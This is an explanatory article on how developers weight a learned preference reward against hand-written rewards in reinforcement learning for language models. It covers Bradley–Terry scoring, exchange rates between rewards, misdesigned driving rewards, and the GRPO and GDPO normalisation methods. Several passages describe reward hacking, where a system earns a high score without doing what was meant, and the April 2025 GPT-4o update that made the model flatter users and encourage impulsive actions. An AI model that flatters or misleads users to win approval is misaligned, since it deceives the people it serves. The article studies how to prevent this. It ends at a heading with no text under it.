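# Weighting Learned Preference Rewards Against Hand-Specified Objectives

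## Why training adds a learned reward to hand-written ones

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and to follow instructions from worked examples. The score often combines parts that come from a model of people's preferences with parts that come from hand-written rules. The developer multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. When the parts favour different outputs, the weights determine which output training reinforces.

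### Policy, reward and reward model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. The number an output earns is its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains classical reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Each action changes the temperature, so controlling the room takes a long chain of choices. In the standard setup for a language model, the model instead gets a prompt, writes a complete reply and receives one score for the whole reply. The bigger difference is that the reward is part of the environment in the classical version, while the developer has to create it for a language model.

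It is easy to write a reward by hand for a thermostat, but nearly impossible to write one for a good reply to somebody's business plan. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the same problem in robotics, where it is unclear how to define a reward for scrambling an egg properly in terms of a robot's sensor readings. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which behaviour was better, and trained a separate network to predict the choices. Such a network is called a reward model, and its score is the learned reward.

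Early experiments by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) support asking people for comparisons rather than numerical scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they report that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks.

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is then

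P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

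Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In the usual procedure, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, labelers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. The developer splits each ranking into pairs (nine replies give 36), and training minimises the average of −log P(preferred reply beats rejected reply). This formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and their units have no fixed relation to those of any other reward.

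### An imperfect stand-in for judgment

A reward model learns the errors in its labels, and labels are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on which story continuation was most positive, and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts.

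More data averages out random labeling errors, but not shortcuts that labelers consistently take. In the same experiments, the team trained a summarisation model that learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. The team had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and checking for copying is a fast way to check accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 of its news summaries accurate, far better than the models that paraphrased. The reward model had therefore captured a real pattern in the labelers' judgments, but not the notion of quality the researchers wanted.

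Harder training makes a flaw like this worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one, meaning the output gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the best-known measurement. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so that the experimenters could compute the true score at every stage. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell. Because the gold standard is itself a model, the curve doesn't show exactly when real people would start to dislike the output. The pattern does match the familiar problem that the 2022 study calls specification gaming or reward hacking, where a system earns a high score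 without doing what its designers meant.

Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that, provided the policy can change enough, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 40%.

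### What hand-written terms supply

A program can check some requirements without a labeler. Wang and colleagues give the standard examples of comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution and running tests on generated code. Developers can also specify a length limit, a required format, or a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Scores and penalties of this kind are hand-specified rewards. They don't require a model of human opinion, but they cover only what their author thought to check. Adding a learned reward is appealing because a correct answer can still be rude or useless to the person who asked.

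Even Ziegler and colleagues, who were studying learned rewards, needed a rule of this sort. They wanted story continuations to stop at the end of a sentence, so they gave any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens (word fragments) a fixed reward of −1. They described the rule as a crude approximation that was easy to build in. They had scaled the learned reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so −1 was one standard deviation below the average. If the fixed score replaced the learned one, as their wording suggests, then a continuation with a learned reward of −1.5 would have scored higher by breaking the rule.

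Researchers were adding human signals to coded rewards before chatbots existed. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to do it in Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. One way was to multiply the output of a model of a human trainer's feedback by a weight and add it to the task reward. They tried several powers of ten as the starting weight and reported the one that earned the most task reward. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents without access to any coded task reward, and got a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They took the penalty from earlier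 work by Jaques and others, but Lambert treats their paper as the start of the field's language-model era.

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone cut the weight on the human signal by 2% after every episode, so that almost none of it remained after 500 episodes. The coded reward defined the task, and they wanted human feedback to speed up learning without changing which behaviour counted as best. Developers who add rewards together now have largely dropped this decay. When a language-model developer fixes the weights for a whole run, the trade-off between the rewards carries through to the finished model.

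### The objective, and two replies to a business plan

Wang and colleagues write the standard training objective with one reward and one penalty. Replacing the single reward with a weighted sum gives the general form:

J(π) = E[ w₀ r(x, y) + w₁ h₁(x, y) + … + wₙ hₙ(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the policy, and J(π) is the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible.
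- x is a prompt from the training set, y is a reply that the policy writes to it, and E is the average over many such prompts and replies.
- r is the learned reward, and w₀ is its weight.
- h₁ to hₙ are the hand-specified rewards, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. A penalty is a reward with a negative value.
- π₀ is the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For each reply, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, then average over the policy's replies. The result is zero when the two models match.
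- β (beta) is the coefficient on that penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

For example, a user might show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Reply A flatters the user and misleads them about the plan, while reply B is blunt and accurate. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, a gap of 1.5, so by the Bradley–Terry formula it predicts that people would pick A about 82% of the time. A hand-written accuracy check scores A at 0 and B at 1. The learned reward has a weight of 1 and the accuracy check has a weight of w, ignoring the KL penalty for now.

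| Reply | Learned reward | Accuracy check | Total | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (flattering, misleading) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B (blunt, accurate) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + w | 1.5 | 2.5 |

B wins only if 0.5 + w is greater than 2.0, so w must exceed 1.5. A developer who sets both weights to 1, perhaps because that looks like equal treatment, has chosen the flattering reply. So has a developer who leaves out the accuracy check, since that is the same as setting w to 0. The arithmetic gives the threshold but doesn't make B the right answer, and the developer determines which reply wins by choosing w.

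The prompt about the business plan is a conflict case, meaning a prompt where two rewards rank the available replies differently. When both rewards favour the same reply, any positive weights would favour it too. The thesis to test is that choosing w decides which goal takes priority when the two conflict, even if nobody intended it to. An engineer may pick w because the training run was stable or because a benchmark score went up, and in doing so also choose between A and B.

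OpenAI has described a similar case in a real product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the reward signals "and their relative weighting" shape the behaviour training produces. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, makes the stronger claim that the new signal overpowered the primary rewards.

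The two replies show how this can happen without anyone changing an existing weight. Suppose a developer adds a user-approval score, with a weight of 1, that gives A one point more than B. The accurate reply now wins only if w is above 2.5. If the developer had set w to 2, the flattering reply would win again.

The GPT-4o case is suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, several things changed at once, and the added signal was another form of human feedback rather than a hand-written rule. The thesis could also be true but unimportant. A badly chosen w would do little harm if real training prompts seldom contained conflict cases, or if a wide range of weights produced similar models.

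## Reading the trade-off that a set of weights implies

Few people could say whether an accuracy check deserves a weight of 1 or 2. Many more could say whether a chatbot should mislead someone about a business plan when the misleading reply is the popular one. A little arithmetic turns the weight into a choice as concrete as that, and someone who knows nothing about training can then accept or reject it. The procedure has four steps:

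1. Find conflict cases. Those where nearly everyone agrees on the better output are the most useful.
2. Multiply each output's scores by the weights and add them up.
3. Check whether the totals put the outputs in the order that people would.
4. Solve for the point of indifference, where the totals are equal, and express it in units that people use outside machine learning.

Step 3 catches weights that are plainly wrong. Step 4 matters because weights that are right for one pair can still be far too lenient on the next.

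### Exchange rates and points of indifference

Take a total of w₀r + w₁h, where r is the learned reward and h is a hand-specified one. If h rises by one unit, the total stays the same only if r falls by w₁/w₀. That ratio is the exchange rate: how much learned reward the objective gives up for one more unit of h. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of quantity a value trade-off, and defines it as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Doubling both weights leaves the ratio alone, and so leaves every ranking alone. (With a KL penalty in the objective, doubling all the reward weights has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.)

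In the business-plan example, w₀ is 1, so the exchange rate is w and the point of indifference is the earlier threshold of 1.5.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts points of learned reward into shares of people, which makes the weight much easier to discuss. For any pair where only one reply passes the accuracy check, the conversion gives these thresholds:

| Weight on the accuracy check (w) | The misleading reply wins if the predicted share of people who would pick it is above |
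| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The row for w = 2 means that training will favour a misleading reply over an accurate one if the reward model predicts that more than 88% of people would pick the misleading one. A developer can explain this to a manager, who may object that popularity should never excuse a false statement. This conversion from weights to percentages holds only while the learned reward keeps its original units, and developers often rescale it.

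A point of indifference can also be a probability. Suppose blunt replies to business plans earn 0.5 from the reward model and pass the accuracy check with probability p. Their average total is 0.5 + wp, which equals the flattering reply's 2.0 when p = 1.5/w. At w = 2, p is 0.75, so the flattering reply scores higher than the average blunt reply if blunt replies pass the check less than 75% of the time.

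### Driving rewards that score a crash above a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran checks like these on published reward functions for self-driving cars. The rewards were all hand-written, but most were sums of several terms, so the arithmetic is the same as for a sum that includes a learned reward. The team collected every paper on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, added some from specialist driving venues for a total of 19, and chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training setup, so the team contacted the other nine research groups for the missing details.

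In Knox and colleagues' conflict case, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. They presumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could calculate each car's total reward under nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total. One of those seven came from a racing video game, which the team said should not be held to real-world safety standards.

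A reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route and calculated 501 points for a drive that ends in a crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for a completed drive. The completed drive scores highest, so the weights don't make crashing a goal, but they do make driving better than staying parked at almost any level of danger.

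Two reward functions passed this test, and for those the team asked how much danger they would allow. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash. The point of indifference is the p at which driving earns the same on average as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. One of the two, by Isele and colleagues, is for a car crossing a road junction. It gives −0.01 for every step of a fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres.

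| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful crossing | 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |
| Waiting until the 20-second limit | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. This is roughly five successful crossings for each crash, or one collision every 110 metres. A car that crashed less often than this would earn more reward by driving than by waiting.

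For comparison, the team estimated how far human drivers travel between police-reported collisions. They took the distance for American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and divided it by 37 to allow for drunkenness. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would have been acceptable.

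These numbers are rough because the team assumed route lengths and speeds for several papers, and because a simulator counts bumps that no driver would report to the police. But even if they were off by a factor of ten or a hundred, the most cautious reward function would still be far less cautious than the teenager. The study also looks at academic research done mostly in simulators, so it doesn't cover the weights companies used in cars on public roads.

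Nobody seems to have chosen these trade-offs on purpose. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process can fit the weights to one algorithm and one length of training run, and it doesn't require anyone to work out the crash rate that the weights permit.

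### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

Lenient penalties have a practical defence, because a car crashes constantly at the start of training. If the crash penalty is very large, the algorithm will correctly learn that its current driving isn't good enough, and the car will sit still and never improve. This problem is serious at the road junction, where a successful crossing scores only 1.8 points more than waiting. The crash penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 for the point of indifference to reach the drunk teenager's level, on the order of 2,000 kilometres per collision.

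Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) warned in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* that too small a weight on keeping to the desired speed could leave the car crawling or stationary.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers should keep the goal separate from the teaching method. The collision weight that will get an unskilled policy to drive depends on how well it drives, so the weight would have to increase as the policy improved. The true trade-off between progress and collisions doesn't depend on the policy's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or writing down the true collision weight first and then training with a smaller one that rises to the true value. They had tested neither suggestion and list a demonstration as future work. The objection may still be right about what is easiest to train,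 but it gives no reason to leave the lenient weight in place at the end or to skip writing down the intended one.

### A weight means nothing without a range

Another of the nine reward functions, by Chen and colleagues, subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving at the ideal speed. The collision penalty is twice the reward for a single time step, so it equals the reward for a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

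Makantasis and colleagues set five weights by trial and error. They gave the collision term a weight of 20 and the speed term a weight of 0.5, and explained that the largest weights went to collisions and obstacles because the car should avoid both. But the speed term can have a larger effect than the collision term, because it multiplies its weight by the square of the gap between actual and desired speed. If the desired speed is 20 metres per second, a stationary car loses 200 points every second, ten times what the collision term subtracts. A further term penalises getting close to the vehicle ahead, so the full penalty for a collision is more than 20.

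Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options when their goals compete, have dealt with this mistake for decades. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out much of the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Their method of setting weights is close to the indifference calculation above. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the decision maker comparing two hypothetical options that differ on two criteria and adjusting the weights until both are equally good.

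*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how a planning committee at the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde weighted twelve measures of the firm's success in 1972. Keeney's first criticism was that the committee chose the weights without explicitly considering the range of each measure. The committee scored each measure from 0 at the bottom of its range to 1 at the top. Retained earnings, for instance, had a weight of 0.12 and a range from 0 to 8% of fees. If the range had stopped at 4%, the same weight would have made each percentage point worth twice as much, assuming that value rises evenly across the range.

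In swing weighting, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards developed, people weight each criterion by how much the gap between its best and worst options matters to them. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), sets out the steps. Participants give 100 to the criterion whose gap matters most. They then rate the other gaps against it, so one that matters half as much gets 50, and the analyst rescales the results to sum to 100%. The guidance uses the example of a family choosing a car. If every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to distinguish them, even if it is the most important thing about a car.

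The same calculation applies to the two replies, where the learned reward differs by 1.5 and the accuracy check by 1. With both weights set to 1, the learned reward accounts for 60% of the sum of these differences and the accuracy check for 40%. Giving them equal influence requires raising the accuracy check's weight to w = 1.5, which is also the point of indifference between the replies.

This is harder in training than when choosing a car, because the options keep changing. The policy writes new replies as it learns, and some may earn a much higher learned reward than any the developer looked at when choosing w. An accuracy check capped at 1 has a fixed swing, but a reward model's score may have no upper limit, so a weight that looked strict about accuracy at the start of training can become lenient later.

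People also don't adjust for ranges very well. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. When people rated importance directly, the range made no difference to their answers. Weights from swing weighting and trade-off questions changed with the range, but by less than the theory requires. Trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. A developer who asks reviewers for weights should expect the answer to depend partly on the wording, and should check it against actual conflict cases.

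A reader can also check how far the weights can move before the ranking changes. In the UK guidance's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10% puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. If reviewers could reasonably disagree by that much, the scores aren't enough to choose between A and C. In the business-plan example, reply B wins for every w between 2 and 4, so a reviewer who would accept any value in that range has little reason to argue over the exact figure for that case.

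Some reviewers will refuse to give a trade-off because they say it depends on something else. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) treats this as a warning sign. Adding up weighted scores assumes that the trade-off between two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. If a reviewer keeps answering "it depends", that assumption may be false.

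### Starting from preferences and working back to weights

Designers can also make the value judgment before setting any weights. One way, which Knox and colleagues propose exploring for self-driving cars, is to express every term as a gain or loss in dollars to the people affected, so that the terms add up without weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. The value judgment is then in the price, where the public can at least see it. It is less obvious how to price other harms, such as a misleading sentence.

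In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) derive the weights from people's choices instead. They begin with a plain description of the task and ask why each goal in it matters, until they reach goals that matter for their own sake. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time. They then choose a measure for each goal, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

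Next, Shi and Knox remove overlap between terms. Two terms that measure the same outcome count it twice, which changes the exchange rate even if the weights stay the same. Knox and colleagues had earlier given the example of a collision penalty alongside a penalty for repair costs, both of which penalize damage to the car. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measurements cause which others, assign a cost to each measurement, and use a standard network algorithm to find the set with the lowest total cost that still accounts for everything of interest.

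The developer sets the weights last, by asking a reviewer to choose between pairs of made-up outcomes. Each choice rules out the weights that are inconsistent with it. For the business plan, the first choice might be between A and B. If the reviewer picks B, w must be at least 1.5. The developer then invents a harder pair, in which the misleading reply leads by 3 points instead of 1.5. If the reviewer picks the misleading reply, w must be below 3. A pair with a lead of 2.25 would split the remaining range in half.

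With more than two rewards, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. Shi and Knox use existing algorithms to choose questions that divide the remaining region close to its middle. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of rewards, but only with the logarithm of the required precision, so a tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of questions per reward.

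This is the most direct answer available to the complaint that nobody justifies their weights, since every limit on the final weights comes from a choice someone made. But the work is theoretical, and Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or trained systems. They stress that the answers can never contradict one another, because each question divides the region that earlier answers left open. This also means that if a reviewer's careless answer excludes the true weights, as it may, no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. Human judgments of text are noisy enough for this to matter, as the disagreements within Ziegler's team showed.

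*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on invasive species, criticizes swing weighting for using unnatural hypothetical outcomes, with every attribute but one at its worst. Its alternative lets an expert give a range of answers and keeps all the weights consistent with those answers, which gives upper and lower bounds on how good each option is. A developer could find a range for w in the same way, then look closely at the conflict cases where the preferred option changes within that range. Shi and Knox address the problem by rounding the numbers and moving the hypothetical outcomes closer to familiar ones.

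### The exception: potential-based shaping

One kind of added reward involves no choice about values, whatever its coefficient. Developers often reward an agent for intermediate progress because the real reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent circles repeatedly, collecting the progress reward on every lap and never reaching the goal.

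Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent the following amount for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted values of F are added up over a whole trip, each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the potential at the end of the trip is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy that starts there, so multiplying F by 10 or by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best.

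For example, a car's potential could be the number of metres it has covered, falling to zero when the trip ends for any reason. Without discounting, the car earns one point per metre and loses all its points at the end. The points guide it during the drive, but a car that crashes after 500 metres finishes with none of these points, the same as a parked car. Under CARLA's reward for progress, by contrast, the crashed car keeps its 500 points.

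Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy come out best unless the developer knows more about the environment. When a language model gets one score for a complete reply, a potential-based term can depend only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to every reply. For example, adding 5 points to both A and B leaves the threshold at w = 1.5. An accuracy check, a length penalty or a format rule gives different amounts to different replies, so its weight is a value choice.

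Developers who describe a term as mere guidance should be able to show that it has this form. In the driving survey, 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, and eight of those ten used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. Even a term with the right form affects how quickly an agent learns, so its coefficient can still influence the policy that a training run of limited length produces.

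## Putting the rewards on a common scale

The threshold of w = 1.5 holds only for the reward model that gave reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. If the developer retrains the reward model and the new one scores every reply twice as high, A scores 4.0, B scores 1.0, and the threshold rises to 3. With w still at 2, A's total is 4.0 and B's is 3.0, so the flattering reply wins.

The two reward models may agree completely about what people prefer. If the developer fits the new one with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that halves every gap between scores, both models predict that 82% of people would pick A. No comparison data could show that one set of scores is right and the other wrong.

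### Where the units of a learned reward come from

The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward doesn't affect how totals compare in a weighted sum, because adding 100 to every learned score raises all the totals equally. The zero point does matter when a fixed number replaces the learned score, as when Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to story continuations without a full stop.

The spread of the scores causes more trouble, partly because it depends on how the developer models noise in people's choices. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that this noise follows a logistic curve. A developer who instead assumed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 would need a gap of only 0.91, not 1.5, to predict the same 82%, and the accurate reply would then win at w = 1.

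The gap between two replies' rewards also depends on the data, because it measures how consistently people choose one reply rather than how much they care. Nearly everyone would pick a reply without a typo over the same reply with one, so the fitted gap would be large even though few people would think the typo important.

The length of training also affects the gap between two replies' scores. If every labeler picked the same reply from a pair, the training loss for that pair is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training and on anything else that limits the scores.

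Once the developer has fixed the formula, a gap of 1.5 between two reward model scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that only the order of the scores is trustworthy. It describes a method called GOPO that replaces the scores with ranks, which would treat an 82% preference the same as a 51% one. To combine the scores with an accuracy check, developers usually rescale the rewards before or after adding them.

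### Normalising after the sum

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, rescales the total. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of replies, often between 4 and 16.
2. The developer's code computes each reply's weighted total, Rⱼ = w₀rⱼ + w₁hⱼ, where j numbers the replies.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the reply's advantage: Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R).
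4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

If a group contains only A and B, and w = 2, the totals are 2.0 and 2.5, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same at w = 200. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two replies, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the totals.

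GRPO subtracts the same number from every total in the group and divides them all by the same number, so it never changes which reply scores higher. The threshold therefore stays at 1.5. It still rises to 3 if the learned scores double, because GRPO rescales after the rewards are summed, which is too late to correct the units of any one reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies these methods to sheet music, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate both the total and the advantage even when the developer gave the others substantial weights. The developer chooses only a reward's weight, but its influence within a group depends on that weight multiplied by the reward's standard deviation.

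### Normalising before the sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed rescaling each reward separately. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, and the work comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already normalised each objective to deal with mismatched scales. With two rewards, the GDPO formula is:

Aⱼ = w₀ (rⱼ − mean(r)) / std(r) + w₁ (hⱼ − mean(h)) / std(h)

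The averages and standard deviations again come from the replies to one prompt. A final step rescales the results across the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the advantages larger. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without this step.

Their main argument against GRPO is that it throws information away. They consider two replies and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, with equal weights:

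| Totals of the two replies | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the batch step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Equal (0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The GDPO paper argues that when one reply passes both checks and the other passes neither, training should reinforce the first more strongly than it would a reply that passes only one. GDPO gives the reply that passes both twice the advantage.

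In another of their examples, GDPO with equal weights gives every reply an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO's advantages would be non-zero. Two of the three replies earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so each has a total of 1. Because each reply earns one reward and misses the other, its two normalised scores are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

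*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that in other groups GDPO can give different advantages to replies with equal total rewards. Suppose that of four replies, one passes only an accuracy check, two pass only a format check, and one passes neither. With equal weights, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the accurate reply and 0.37 to each of the two that passed the format check, because fewer replies passed the accuracy check, which makes its standard deviation smaller. *BalCapRL* treats this difference as finer-grained information. But GDPO ranks the accurate reply above the other two even though the developer, by setting equal weights, declared all three equally good.

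### What normalisation does to the exchange rate

For the business plan, the learned scores of 2.0 and 0.5 become +0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. The accuracy scores of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71. With both weights at 1, the replies tie, and B wins at any w above 1. Doubling the learned scores no longer makes a difference, so GDPO does fix the problem of units.

GDPO fixes this by discarding the size of the gap. If the reward model had scored A at 0.51 and B at 0.50, A would still get +0.71 and B −0.71. A preference the reward model puts at barely over 50% would count as much as one at 82% or 95%. The earlier table matching each value of w to a share of people no longer applies, because in a group of two the threshold under GDPO is w = 1 whatever the share. Larger groups keep the relative sizes of the gaps, but GDPO still rescales every group to the same overall spread.

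In the original units, one more point of accuracy is now worth this much learned reward:

(w₁ / w₀) × std(r) / std(h)

Both standard deviations depend on the replies the policy writes, so the exchange rate differs from prompt to prompt and changes during training. Suppose the policy writes 16 replies. If half pass the accuracy check, passing earns 1.9 more normalised points than failing. If only one passes, or only one fails, the difference is 4 points, so accuracy has about twice as much weight. If all 16 pass, every reply gets the same accuracy score, so accuracy has no effect on that prompt. When a score is nearly constant, dividing by its standard deviation could make tiny differences very large. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, explain that adding a small constant to the standard deviation keeps the normalised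 score stable.

The imbalance also shows up across a whole batch. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward's advantage energy as the sum of its squared advantages over a batch. Under idealised GDPO, this energy is proportional to the share of prompts where the replies differ on that reward. If replies nearly always differ in learned reward but differ in accuracy on only 10% of prompts, the learned reward has about ten times the energy at equal weights. The paper's correction divides each reward's weight by the square root of that reward's share, which would multiply the accuracy weight by about 3.2.

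Normalising is therefore a decision about how much each goal counts, even though it looks like a technical setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows that a single configuration option switches on the GDPO method in TRL, an open-source training library. At w = 1.2, changing that option would reverse the result for the business plan, since A wins if the algorithm adds the rewards first and B wins if it normalises them first. Anyone reviewing a set of weights also needs to know how that option is set.

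A fixed scale, like the one Ziegler and colleagues took from the original model's outputs, avoids part of the difficulty. Dividing by one constant everywhere gives the learned reward stable units and preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. If the standard deviation on those outputs were 0.75, the gap between A and B would become 2.0, and the threshold for w would be 2 for the whole run. The developer must recalculate the threshold after retraining the reward model, but can then state it as a single number.

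### Does GDPO train better models?

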